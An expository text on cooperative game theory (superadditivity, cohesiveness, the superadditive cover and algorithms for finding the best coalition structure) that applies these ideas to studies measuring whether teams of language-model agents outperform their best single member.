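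Sharing the proceeds can also weaken the incentive to work. Aumann and Dreze mention two independent farmers who merge, divide the labor more efficiently and still produce less, because each works with less care. Suppose a farmer who makes an effort e produces 10e and bears a cost of e²/2. Each farmer alone chooses an effort of 10 and nets 50, for a total of 100. Merging raises each farmer's output to 11e, and they split the total equally. Each now keeps only 5.5 for each unit of effort and reduces effort to 5.5. Together they produce 121 at a cost of 30.25, which leaves 90.75, or 9.25 less than they netted apart. If a contract could fix each farmer's effort at 11, and not just their shares, they would net 121 together, a gain of 21.

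The argument that merged groups can repeat their old behavior still stands, but these objections identify cases where doing so is impossible or lowers their payoff. Aumann and Dreze conclude that v should reflect these obstacles for every coalition they affect, including those that agents only threaten to form. *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions* (Chalkiadakis, Elkind and colleagues, 2010) goes further and doesn't assume superadditivity at all, because in many realistic settings a coalition of everybody is harmful, impossible or not guaranteed to form.

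Superadditivity doesn't guarantee that all the agents will merge. Aumann and Dreze credit the game theorist Michael Maschler with an example in which three similar players are worth 0 alone, 8 in pairs and 9 all together. The game is superadditive, but if two of the players meet for lunch without the third, they will probably agree to take 4 each. Inviting the third would raise the total by 1 but would probably leave everyone with 3.

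### How many comparisons

To count the comparisons, put each of the n agents in S, in T or in neither. This gives 3ⁿ arrangements. Of these, 2ⁿ leave S empty, 2ⁿ leave T empty and one does both, so removing them leaves 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1. Every pair of coalitions appears twice in this list because S and T can swap names, so the number of comparisons is

(3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1) / 2.

Testing superadditivity on every pair of disjoint, non-empty coalitions takes 6 comparisons for three agents, 28,501 for ten and about 1.7 billion for twenty. A computer can manage all of these, since each comparison needs only one addition. Finding the worth of each of the million or so coalitions of twenty agents is usually much harder.

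Structure in the game reduces the number of comparisons, as it reduces the number of worths to compute. If ten agents are identical, only the sizes of the two merging groups matter, so 25 comparisons are enough. A formula for v may allow a single proof that covers every merger, as in the carbon-farming model. Without such a proof, checking a sample of mergers can disprove superadditivity but can't prove it.

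### Charging the three firms for coordination

The three firms passed all six comparisons in the first section, but their worths did not depend on how many firms had to coordinate. Now suppose that each pair of firms in a coalition must spend c million dollars a year on meetings and aligning their systems. A coalition of two contains one pair and a coalition of three contains three, so AB and AC are each worth 50 − c, BC is worth 80 − c and ABC is worth 100 − 3c. The single firms are still worth 10, 20 and 30.

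| Merger | Gain at no cost | Gain at cost c | Gain at c = 8 | Pays while |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 20 | 20 − c | 12 | c ≤ 20 |
| A with C | 10 | 10 − c | 2 | c ≤ 10 |
| B with C | 30 | 30 − c | 22 | c ≤ 30 |
| AB with C | 20 | 20 − 2c | 4 | c ≤ 10 |
| AC with B | 30 | 30 − 2c | 14 | c ≤ 15 |
| BC with A | 10 | 10 − 2c | −6 | c ≤ 5 |

The game stays superadditive only while c ≤ 5, because the weakest merger, adding A to B and C, gains 10 before costs and creates two new pairs. In general, merging groups of s and t members creates s × t new pairs, so joining two groups of five creates 25.

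At c = 8, the worths are AB 42, AC 42, BC 72 and ABC 76. The three firms earn more merged than separate, 76 against 60. Someone who made only that comparison would approve the full merger, although merging only B and C would bring the total to 82. This mistake is possible whenever c lies between 5 and 13⅓. Pairwise costs make it easy to miss, because the gains from the early mergers outweigh the loss from the last one.

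Airiau calls a game subadditive when no merger gains anything, which happens here once c reaches 30. When c is above 5 but below 30, some mergers gain and others lose. Airiau describes this mixed case as the most difficult and interesting. A later section covers the search for the best grouping.

The way the firms organize their work can matter as much as the cost of each link. Suppose A and C each coordinate only with B, which passes on whatever the other needs to know. ABC then has two links instead of three and is worth 100 − 2c. Adding A to BC gains 10 − c, and the whole game stays superadditive up to c = 10. At c = 8, ABC is worth 84 instead of 76, slightly more than the 82 from leaving A out. Before rejecting a merger because of coordination costs, it is worth checking whether every firm needs to coordinate directly with every other.

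### Weaker conditions

If the only proposal is for all the agents to join at once, it is enough that the grand coalition earns at least as much as the coalitions in any partition of the agents earn in total, even if some smaller mergers would lower the total payoff. The Ohio State University lecture notes *Cooperative Game Theory* call a game with this property cohesive. When agents can't transfer payoff, Manea (2017) requires that for every outcome possible under any partition, the grand coalition can produce one that each agent likes at least as much.

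Every superadditive game is cohesive, because merging the groups in a partition one after another never lowers the total. The converse is false. In the cartel, with outsiders acting separately, one firm is worth 9, two are worth 16 and all three are worth 36. The full merger is worth more than three single firms (27) or a pair plus a single firm (25). But merging only two of the firms loses 2, so the game is cohesive without being superadditive. Firms that negotiate in stages might therefore never reach the profitable full merger, because the first merger lowers their total. Cohesiveness is the weaker condition, but it can take more work to check. Saad and colleagues give the number of partitions of ten agents as 115,975, about four times the number of comparisons for superadditivity.

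Another relaxation considers only mergers in which one agent joins a coalition. *The Intermediate Set and Limiting Superdifferential for Coalition Games* (2015) calls a game weakly superadditive if these mergers never lose value. With three agents, every merger has a single agent on at least one side, so the condition is the same as superadditivity. With four or more agents, the two conditions can differ. Suppose single agents are worth 0, pairs and trios are worth 10, and all four agents together are worth 15. Adding one agent never loses value, but merging two pairs reduces their total value from 20 to 15.

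Test scores need a different kind of condition. If two AI agents each score 0.9 out of 1 on a task, superadditivity would require them to score 1.8 together, which is impossible. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, compare the pair with its better member instead:

v({1, 2}) ≥ max(v({1}), v({2})).

They call this max-superadditivity. Their collaboration tax is the better member's score minus the pair's score, so it is positive exactly when the condition fails. They define the condition for two agents. The natural extension to any two coalitions requires a merged coalition to be worth at least as much as the better of its parts, so adding members never lowers a coalition's worth. If no worth is negative, every superadditive game satisfies this extended condition.

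The three firms show how far apart these conditions can be:

| Condition | Holds for the three firms while |
|---|---|
| Every merger is worth at least the sum of its parts (superadditivity) | c ≤ 5 |
| ABC is worth at least as much as every partition (cohesiveness) | c ≤ 5 |
| Every merger is worth at least its better part (max-superadditivity) | c ≤ 10 |
| ABC is worth at least as much as the three firms apart | c ≤ 13⅓ |

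At c = 8, ABC earns 76 and BC earns 72, so the full merger satisfies max-superadditivity. But A would earn 10 alone, so ABC earns 6 less than A and BC would earn separately.

The right comparison depends on what the agents would do apart. The firms would run separate businesses and their profits would add up, so the merger has to beat the sum. If two agents would only attempt the same question and one answer is needed, the pair has to beat its better member. If they could work on different questions instead, the pair has to beat their combined total. Suppose each agent can answer ten questions an hour and gets nine right. A pair that works jointly on ten questions and gets them all right beats its better member, but the two agents could have answered eighteen correctly in the same hour by working separately.

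## Measuring whether teams of AI agents outperform their members

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can work as agents that carry out long tasks, use tools and send messages to one another. Researchers can run the same team on the same task dozens of times and then run its members alone, which nobody can do with firms or countries. They can therefore measure directly whether the agents do better together than alone.

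### One model against two copies of it

Sun and colleagues built 32 puzzles that a single model can usually solve when it has all the information. The puzzles involve finding a path through a maze, answering a question about a family tree or a network, or fitting meetings into people's schedules. The researchers split each puzzle into two partial views, neither of which is enough to find the answer. In the main condition, two copies of a model get one view each and exchange up to 50 rounds of messages. For comparison, a single copy gets the whole puzzle and one chance to revise its answer. In a third condition, a single copy gets both partial views and has to merge them. A program scores every answer from 0 to 1.

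They tested eleven models from seven providers, with 50 runs per condition. These are the average scores:

| Kind of puzzle | One copy, whole puzzle | One copy, both partial views | Two copies, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (mazes, routes) | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relational (family trees, networks) | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Constraints (schedules, seating plans) | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

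The collaboration tax is the first column minus the last. Having to merge the two views lowers a single copy's score by 0.03 to 0.05. Merging them through conversation lowers the score by a further 0.10 to 0.27, which is 80 to 86% of the total loss. Weaker models lose more, and the weakest lose about half of their score. On the constraint puzzles, the tax was negative for two strong models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, meaning that pairs of each did better than one copy.

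### Four places where conversations fail

Sun and colleagues collected 700 descriptions of failed conversations and sorted the failures into four stages. At the grounding stage, an agent makes a claim that neither agent's view supports. In one run, an agent swapped the rows and columns of its own street map and announced walls that didn't exist, and its partner never questioned them. At the querying stage, agents don't ask for facts they lack. Two agents working on a logic puzzle took turns announcing clues without asking each other for anything specific, and got 1 of 12 entries right.

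When integration fails, the agents never write down what their two views imply together. One pair agreed on the first step through a maze and then stopped. When re-derivation fails, an agent accepts an answer without recomputing it. In another maze, an agent drew a combined map with a wall on one square, proposed a route through that square, and ended the conversation before its partner could reply. About two thirds of the failed conversations broke down at two or more stages, and 13% broke down at none.

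Sun and colleagues then added one instruction per stage to the agents' prompt. Agents had to cite the source of every claim, ask their partner a specific question early, list the combined facts before proposing an answer, and recompute the answer before either agent ended the conversation. These instructions recovered 38% of the tax, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24 to 52%. The first three instructions alone recovered only 10%.

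The 38% figure should be treated with some caution. It corresponds to a rise of 0.079 in the pairs' average score, but an appendix reports a rise of only 0.037, from 0.402 to 0.439, on 31 of the tasks. The starting score of 0.402 is also far below the average of about 0.62 for pairs of all eleven models, so the experiment probably relied on weaker models, and stronger ones may have less to gain. The instructions also made the conversations 43% longer in characters, although the agents took fewer turns.

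Training can reduce some of the same faults. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), the share of conversations in which agents ignored their teammates' input fell from 26.3% to 22.8% after training. The share in which they withheld information stayed at about 18.5%.

### Pairs of different models

Sun and colleagues also paired three strong models with a weak one, GPT-4.1 nano, and let each partner speak first in turn:

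| Strong partner | Strong member's figure | Weak member's figure | Pair, strong partner first | Pair, weak partner first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.352 | 0.731 | 0.732 |
| GPT-5 | 0.932 | 0.352 | 0.706 | 0.756 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.802 | 0.352 | 0.728 | 0.718 |

Superadditivity would require Sonnet and nano to score at least 0.869 + 0.352 = 1.221 together, but the maximum score is 1. All six pairs also fail the weaker test of max-superadditivity, because each pair's average score is below that of its better member.

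They also divide each pair's score by the Shapley value, which gives each member its average contribution over the two orders of joining. Sonnet's share is 0.624 and nano's is 0.107, both below the members' own figures. This does not show how well the pair worked, because the members' own figures add up to more than 1. Even with a perfect pair score, the shares would be about 0.76 and 0.24, and both would still fall short. The same is true of the other two pairs.

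The main text describes the members' scores as those of two copies of the same model working together, but the appendix formally defines them as those of a single agent with the whole puzzle. The appendix also reports that Sonnet scores 0.945 alone and GPT-5 scores 0.994, so the 0.869 and 0.932 in the table must be two-copy scores. The pairs therefore fall short of their best member by more than Sun and colleagues report. Sonnet paired with nano, for example, scores 0.21 below Sonnet alone, not 0.14 below as the table suggests.

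The two-copy scores are still useful for choosing a partner. Replacing one of two Sonnet copies with nano lowers the score by 0.138, and replacing one of two nano copies with Sonnet raises it by 0.379. The mixed pair scores above 0.611, the midpoint of the two-copy scores. This pattern needs further testing before it can be treated as a rule, because there are only three mixed pairs and all contain the same weak model.

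### Whether one agent could have all the information

The single agent in these experiments sees the whole puzzle. That baseline suits someone deciding whether to split a job they could give to one agent, but not cases where the information can't be pooled, for instance because two companies hold confidential data. Each agent's worth alone is then what it can achieve with half the puzzle, so a pair can do far worse than a fully informed agent and still do far better than either member alone.

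The same choice of baseline affects earlier work. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on small mazes. They made two copies of each map and hid about half the squares in each copy. An agent working alone got both copies, while agents in a pair got one each and had to agree on every move. Over 100 runs per model, nearly all models did worse in pairs.

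When the strong model o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did, where a score of 1 means reaching the goal. A single opening message from o3 also substantially improved the results of two weak models, mainly because it gave them a shared coordinate system. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of maze and varied what the agents sent each other. Sending a probability for each possible move often worked no better than sending one proposed move. It did work better once the researchers corrected the probabilities so that moves rated at 70% were right about 70% of the time.

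Programming teams face a similar problem when each programmer has a separate coding agent. In *CooperBench* (2026), two agents each added a feature to the same software, and both features worked in 25% of cases, around 50% lower than when one agent built both. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) uses a single agent with all the requirements as an upper limit, because no agent has them all in the setting it studies. The gap between a team and this limit shows how much the team could gain from better coordination, but it doesn't show that the programmers should have refused to cooperate.

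### Giving both sides the same budget

Teams usually use more computation than a single agent, and extra computation improves results by itself. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, therefore set the same limit on thinking tokens, the word fragments a model produces while reasoning, for one agent and for five kinds of team. The questions required combining several facts. The table gives average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions, with the best of the five team designs at each limit:

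| Limit on thinking tokens | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.290 | 0.390 | 0.418 | 0.421 | 0.427 | 0.426 |
| Best team design | 0.370 | 0.380 | 0.388 | 0.403 | 0.420 | 0.423 |

Teams clearly beat a single agent only at 100 tokens, where the limit cuts off the single agent's reasoning. From 500 tokens upward the single agent leads, but by 10,000 the lead is only 0.003. Neither had to use all the tokens allowed, and the single agent usually used far fewer than the teams, so its advantage per token is larger than its advantage in accuracy. All the questions were text-only and allowed no tools, so the results don't cover many of the jobs people give to teams.

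Tran and Kiela also argue from theory that a single agent that uses all its information perfectly can do at least as well as a team that passes messages. An agent computes its messages from what it knows, so a message can't contain more information about the answer than the agent started with. But real models don't use long or confusing text perfectly. When the researchers replaced 70% of the text with random words, a team that worked through the question in steps overtook the single agent.

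*PACE* (2026) combines 360 comparisons between teams of AI agents and a single model that makes several attempts. Teams scored 0.051 lower on average and outscored the single model in 24% of the comparisons.

Even a larger budget doesn't guarantee that a team matches its best member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) let four different models discuss a question for four rounds and then vote. On five sets of test questions, the teams did 6.3 to 41.1% worse than their best member. Telling a team which member was the expert did not close the gap, because the agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and the others'. Human teams, by contrast, usually match their expert once they know who it is. Because the agents compromised, a member told to sabotage the team did little damage.

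### Teams that win

The best evidence for teams comes from tasks where a program can check every attempt. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 12 such tasks, including speeding up code for graphics chips and writing formal proofs. In each team, ten copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, worked for 12 hours and shared notes on a forum. They were compared with independent agents that had the same time but no forum.

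On a task that involved classifying the nodes of a network, a single agent scored 52.1 on average and a team of ten scored 79.0. Ten agents working separately can submit the best of their ten attempts, so the team should be compared with that best attempt, which scored 69.1 on average. Teams of ten beat the best of ten independent agents on 8 of the 12 tasks.

A short calculation shows how much better a team has to be. If scores follow a bell-shaped normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent attempts is

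μ + σ × a_N,

where a_N is about 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for a hundred. For single agents on the network task, σ was 11.8, which predicts 52.1 + 1.54 × 11.8 ≈ 70.3 for the best of ten, close to the measured 69.1. A team of ten has to score more than 1.54σ above a single agent to justify merging. On this task, it scored 2.3σ above. The scores on some other tasks are far from normal, and the formula predicts correctly which side wins with 100 agents on 9 of the 12 tasks.

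With 100 agents, ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30% on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried both. A single team makes only one attempt, so it can't benefit from choosing the best of several. On two of the four tasks, the team of 100 scored below the best of 100 independent agents. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a smaller scale, with accuracy peaking somewhere between one and seven agents while costs grew roughly in proportion to team size.

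*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) reports that four cooperating Claude Code agents, practicing a robot toast-making task in parallel, scored 92.2 after 4.9 hours. One agent with a larger practice budget scored 63.3 after 13.7 hours. A team can also be worth having for its speed alone. When Codex, a different agent, did the same task, a team of two only matched the single agent's score, but it finished in 9.2 hours instead of 14.2.

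Whether teams of coding agents outperform single agents depends heavily on how researchers treat cost. Samway and D'souza (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, found that teams do better on long programming tasks but cost three to seven times as much. Giving some of the work to cheaper models reduced the cost. A team with a strong lead agent and cheap planners got 47.5% of the improvement of an all-strong team for 13.9% of its extra cost, but using cheap models to write the code made the results worse.

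Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, found that letting an agent delegate work to helpers raised the share of tests passed on randomly chosen tasks by 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. A single agent did as well or better when its cost matched the team's.

### Which tasks suit a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of models, team designs and six kinds of task, with the same cap on total steps for teams and single agents. The average effect of using a team was −0.3%, but the effect varied widely by task. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 0.631 against 0.349 for a single agent, a gain of 80.8%. On crafting items in Minecraft, every team design did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70%.

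The financial questions had parts that separate agents could research at the same time, such as company filings and news. A single agent could craft an item in three consecutive steps: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory, and used up its budget on messages. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) reports the same contrast. Generic teams scored below a single agent on coding tasks whose steps depend on each other, while a more selective system of helpers got the best scores on research tasks.

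Even for parallel work, the benefit may not come from having more than one agent. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models a task with W independent branches of length L. If one agent keeps everything in a single growing text, its errors grow with (WL)². If each branch starts with a fresh text, they grow with W × L², plus a penalty for each handoff. With ten branches, the single text therefore gives an error term ten times as large, before counting handoffs. But a single agent that clears its text between branches gets the same advantage. Similarly, Lyu and colleagues found that one agent made faster early progress in a chain of fresh sessions than in one long session on all three tasks they tried.

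Checking is the other feature associated with team gains. It lets a team pick its best attempt and discard bad ones before they spread, but single agents can also check their work. On a hard task called atlas, which required rebuilding a database tool, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 47% of the hidden tests and an agent with helpers passed 77%. When Lyu and colleagues told the single agent to examine the original tool's behavior first and check its own program against it, the agent passed 75%.

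Teams also need room to improve on a single agent. Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. That threshold is a rough guide at best. Their statistical model explains just over a third of the variation in results, and Wang and colleagues' teams gained a lot on several tasks where a single agent already averaged about 50 points out of 100.

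### Running a fair test

A fair test compares the team with the best its members could do without it. A single agent should get the same information, tools, checking program and total budget as the team. It should also be free to use that budget well, for example by making several attempts, checking its work or starting afresh. Otherwise, the team may appear better only because the single agent was set up poorly.

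The baseline should be the best single member, chosen on different tasks from those in the comparison. Suppose four members each have a true accuracy of 50% and answer 100 questions. By luck alone, the highest of the four scores will be about 55%. With that score as the baseline, a team that is just as good as its members would look 5 points worse.

Detecting small differences also takes many tasks. With 20 tasks, the number Kim and colleagues used for their two programming benchmarks, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 points. If a team succeeds on 65% of tasks and a single agent on 60%, each must be tested on about 750 tasks for the difference to be at least twice its standard error, assuming the two sets of tasks are independent. Testing both on the same tasks reduces that number.

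Finally, the researcher should convert scores into a quantity that can be summed, such as money, and subtract the costs. Suppose a solved task is worth $40. A single agent solves 60 out of 100 tasks and spends $5 on each attempt, so its worth is 2,400 − 500 = $1,900. A team of three solves 65 and spends $15 on each attempt, so its worth is 2,600 − 1,500 = $1,100. The team scores higher but is worth less because its five extra successes cost an additional $1,000. It would be worth more than the single agent only if a solved task were worth more than $200.

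Measuring worth in dollars also allows the full superadditivity test, which a 0-to-1 score rules out. If there is enough work to keep all three agents busy separately, they are worth 3 × $1,900 = $5,700 in total. A team that takes as long as one agent to get through 100 tasks would have to be worth more than that.

Results like these go out of date when the models change. On atlas, helpers added 30 points with GPT-5.6 Sol. With GPT-6.1 Sol, two generations later in the same family, a single agent passed 88% of the tests and helpers added only 2 points.

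## Splitting the agents into several coalitions when one does not pay

When some mergers lose value, the agents may do best in several coalitions, and someone has to work out which agents belong together. The natural aim is the partition with the highest total worth. Three firms have only five partitions, each made up of one to three coalitions, or blocks. If every pair of firms in a coalition spends 8 million dollars a year on coordination, as in the earlier example, the totals in millions are:

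| Partition | Worths of the blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All three separate | 10 + 20 + 30 | 60 |
| A with C, B alone | 42 + 20 | 62 |
| A with B, C alone | 42 + 30 | 72 |
| All together | 76 | 76 |
| B with C, A alone | 72 + 10 | 82 |

The best choice is to join B and C and leave A out.

### Terms within each block

The conditions on payoffs now apply block by block. Aumann and Dreze require two things of a payoff vector x for a given partition:

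x(P) = v(P) for every block P, and x_i ≥ v({i}) for every agent i.

Each block divides exactly what it earns among its own members, and every agent gets at least its stand-alone worth. These payoffs are possible when every block is worth at least the sum of its members' stand-alone worths. In the best partition, A gets 10, while B and C divide 72, with at least 20 for B and 30 for C. B and C can bargain over the remaining 22.

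Although A works alone, it still affects the bargain between B and C. Aumann and Dreze measure what a member of a block could earn by recruiting partners from other blocks and paying them what they get now. If B left C and joined A, the pair would earn 42, and B would keep 32 after paying A its 10. C could do the same, so each can demand at least 32, where B could otherwise demand only 20 and C only 30. In the divisions that no group could improve on, A gets 10 and B and C each get between 32 and 40.

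Aumann and Dreze use the same reasoning to reach a result about interchangeable agents, which they illustrate with professors. Suppose two universities each employ a game theorist, and the two game theorists are equally productive everywhere but one is paid less. The university with the higher-paid game theorist could replace them with the other at a small raise and share the rest of the saving among its staff. Any division that no group can improve on must therefore pay the two the same. The argument works only when they are in different blocks, because a university that already employs both cannot replace one with the other.

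### The superadditive cover

Aumann and Dreze also turn any game into a superadditive one by giving each coalition credit for its best way of splitting up. The new game is the superadditive cover, written v̂:

v̂(S) = the highest total worth of any partition of S.

For the three firms, the cover changes only the worth of ABC, from 76 to v̂(ABC) = 82. The pairs keep their worths of 42, 42 and 72 because the firms in each pair are worth more together than apart. The cover is the smallest superadditive game in which no coalition is worth less than in the original game.

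The core is the set of divisions that give every coalition at least its worth. Aumann and Dreze prove that if the core for some partition is not empty, it equals the core of the cover.

1. Suppose a division gives every coalition at least v. Take any coalition S and split it in the best way. Each piece gets at least its own worth, so S gets at least v̂(S). Replacing v with v̂ therefore rules out no divisions.
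2. The partition must have the highest possible total. If another partition were worth more, its blocks would be worth more in total than all the agents now receive, so at least one of those blocks would be getting less than its worth.
3. Conversely, a division in the core of the cover pays out v̂(N) in total and gives every block of the partition at least its worth. By step 2, the blocks' worths add up to v̂(N), so each block gets exactly what it earns.

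A partition with less than the highest total is therefore never stable, because some group could earn more by leaving. For example, if A and B work together and C works alone, A needs at least 10 of the pair's 42, which leaves B at most 32. C gets 30, so B and C receive at most 62 between them, but they could earn 72 together.

More than one partition can reach the highest total. In *Computational Coalition Formation*, Elkind, Rahwan and Jennings describe four agents with two units of resources each and a task that takes four units and pays 1. Any two agents can do the task, so two pairs earn 2, but all four together earn only 1. If the agents form two pairs and each gets ½, no group can do better. If all four merge, some pair gets ½ or less between them and could earn 1 by leaving. There are three ways to form the pairs, and by the theorem all three have the same core.

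### When the cover describes a real option

The number 82 is useful only if the firms can earn it under one agreement. This requires that the blocks can all earn their worths at the same time. In the emissions example they cannot if outsiders stay together, because the cover then values the four countries at 38, but they can never earn more than 32.

The members also have to be able to run their businesses separately after signing. If a full merger puts the firms under one management that has to coordinate all three, they are worth 76, even if they could have earned more under a looser contract.

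Some ways of dividing 82 require payments between blocks. The Shapley value, which pays each agent its average contribution over all orders of joining, gives A about 12.3, B 32.3 and C 37.3 when applied to the cover. B and C would then pay A about 2.3 a year, although A does no work with them. Such a payment may be illegal, especially if it looks like a reward for not competing. Aumann and Dreze show that if the firms can't make payments between blocks, the corresponding rule is to apply the Shapley value within each block, which gives A 10, B 31 and C 41. A and B then have a reason to leave, because they get 41 between them and could earn 42.

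### Partitions that agents choose for other reasons

The agents may not choose the partition with the highest total. Two of three agents may make a deal without the third, as in Maschler's lunch example. Aumann and Dreze add that agents also group themselves for reasons that are hard to measure or to prove to others, or that are deliberately kept out of the bargaining.

Their example is the division of academics into countries. A rich country could hire all the professors of a small one at much higher salaries, but most would rather live at home. An economist could put a money value on that preference and include it in the worths. The professors who love their country most would then have the least credible threats to leave, so they would be paid the least. Everyone concerned might prefer to keep such feelings out of salary negotiations. The analyst can respect that by taking the countries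 as fixed and measuring the worths in money alone.

Fixing the blocks in advance makes it easy to excuse a bad partition by appealing to reasons outside the model. The analyst should at least compute how much more the best partition would earn, so that the agents know what they give up by preferring another.

### Finding the best partition

The number of partitions grows very quickly with the number of agents. A new agent can join any block of an existing partition or start its own, so each partition of n agents into i blocks gives i + 1 partitions of n + 1 agents. Three agents have five partitions, four have 15, and twenty have about 5.2 × 10¹³. A computer checking a million partitions per second would need more than a year and a half for twenty agents.

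Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1999), in *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees*, showed how good a partition an incomplete search can guarantee when no coalition has negative worth. They start with the grand coalition and all the ways of splitting the n agents into two blocks. There are (2ⁿ − 2)/2 such splits, because every coalition except the grand coalition is paired with the agents it leaves out. Together with the grand coalition, that makes 2ⁿ⁻¹ partitions, and every coalition appears in one of them.

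Let M be the highest worth of any coalition. The search includes a partition that contains a coalition worth M, and the other block is worth at least 0, so the best partition found is worth at least M. The best partition overall has at most n blocks, each worth at most M, so its total is at most nM. The search therefore finds a partition worth at least 1/n of the highest possible total.

No search can guarantee anything after examining fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹ partitions. An unexamined coalition could be worth any amount, so the search has to cover every coalition. Agent 1 belongs to 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions, and each partition contains exactly one of them, so covering them all takes at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ partitions. Sandholm and colleagues also prove that any choice other than the grand coalition and all the two-way splits needs more, because a search that skips a two-way split has to cover its two coalitions in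 separate partitions.

For twenty agents, the minimum search covers 524,288 partitions, about a hundred-millionth of the total, but it guarantees only a twentieth of the best value. The worst case occurs when every agent is worth 1 alone and every larger coalition is worth nothing. Also checking the partition with every agent alone rules out this case and raises the guarantee to a tenth. Checking all 15,865 partitions into 19 or 18 blocks as well raises it to a seventh. Further improvements require much more searching.

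If the analyst already has a table of all the worths, there is a faster method that finds the best partition exactly. It computes the best total for each coalition, starting with the smallest:

1. The best total for a single agent is its worth.
2. For each pair, compare the pair's worth with the sum of its members' worths, and keep the higher number.
3. For each larger coalition, compare its worth with every way of splitting it in two, using the best totals already found for the two parts. Keep the highest number and note the split that produced it.

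For the firms, the last step compares 76 with 10 + 72, 20 + 42 and 30 + 42, and keeps the largest, 82. The numbers this method produces are the superadditive cover. Each way of splitting a coalition in two gives one pair of coalitions with no member in common, so finding the best partition takes as many comparisons as testing superadditivity. For twenty agents that is about 1.7 billion comparisons, while the number of partitions is roughly 30,000 times larger.

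Newer algorithms skip much of this work. For four agents, a program never has to split coalitions of three, because it can reach every partition by splitting the group of four and then the pairs. Programs can also rule out whole families of partitions at once. For partitions into blocks of one, four and five agents, a program adds the highest worth of any coalition of each size. If the sum doesn't beat the worth of the best partition found so far, it skips them all.

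In *Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2024), a method based on the first idea took 1.7 seconds for 20 agents and 57 minutes for 27. The newer algorithm in *Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2026) takes at most about 1 second for 20 agents and 7.9 seconds for 22, compared with 12.3 seconds for 22 agents with the 2024 method. Each additional agent still roughly triples the work in the worst case. At that rate the 2024 method would take about 170 years for 40 agents and need a table of about a trillion coalition worths.

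With hundreds of agents, a program can only look for a good partition. *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from a partition, generates others by merging or splitting blocks, moves to the best of these and remembers the best one found so far. Several searches run at once and avoid repeating each other's work. The method handles thousands of agents and can stop at any time, but it gives no guarantee about the result. By the argument above, no method could give one without making assumptions about the worths.

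Such assumptions can make the problem easy. If twenty agents are identical, only the sizes of the coalitions matter, and there are 627 ways to choose them. The problem gets harder when a coalition's worth depends on how the outsiders group themselves, because the best total for some of the agents then depends on what the rest do, and a program can't solve the parts separately.

### Agents that belong to several coalitions

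A partition puts every agent in exactly one block, but many agents divide their time. Chalkiadakis and colleagues let each agent split its resources among several coalitions. Suppose any two of three agents can together earn 10 if each puts in a week of work, or 5 if each puts in half a week, and that no agent earns anything alone or in a group of three. The best partition earns 10 and leaves one agent idle. If each agent instead spends half its week working with each of the others, the three pairs earn 15 in total.

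When coalitions overlap, it is harder to say what leaving one means. In an example from Chalkiadakis and colleagues, two construction companies are building a campus and a hospital together, and the second considers withdrawing from the campus to work on something more profitable. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the first company would then remove it from the hospital project too. Chalkiadakis and colleagues define three versions of the core, based on different answers to questions like this. They prove that under the version closest to the usual core, every stable outcome has the highest possible total, just as with separate blocks.

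### Language models that choose their own coalitions

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, let language models form the coalitions themselves. They used six agents, two each running GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. In each episode, the agents received a question and a starting partition, then took turns deciding whether to stay in their coalition or move, for up to 30 rounds.

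Guo and colleagues wanted to know how often the agents reach a Nash-stable partition. A partition is Nash-stable if no agent would prefer to move to another coalition or work alone, assuming that everybody else stays put. The definition considers only moves by one agent at a time, and it doesn't require the coalition that the agent joins to accept it. They ran 2,400 episodes, 400 for each of six methods. These are four of the methods:

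| Method | Stable partitions | Same answer when asked again | Accuracy on the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 28.3% | – | 0.58 |
| Asking for a preference directly | 41.8% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Asking the agent to reason step by step | 58.4% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Asking about skills, gaps, likely results and coordination costs | 73.2% | 0.86 | 0.81 |

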